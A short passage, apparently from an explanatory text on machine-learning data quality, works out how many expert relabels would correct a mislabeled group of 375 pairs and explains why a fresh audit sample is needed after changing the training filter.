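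Neither readmission nor an unfiltered run can correct the group of 375 pairs, because 300 of its original labels are wrong. Experts who make no errors would need to relabel about 141 randomly chosen pairs from the group before most of its labels were correct. That is more than a third of the group but only 14% of the dataset, so finding the group first saves most of the relabeling work.

After any of these changes, the developer needs a new audit sample. The old one influenced the choice of filter, and if its corrected labels were used in training, the model may have memorised them.
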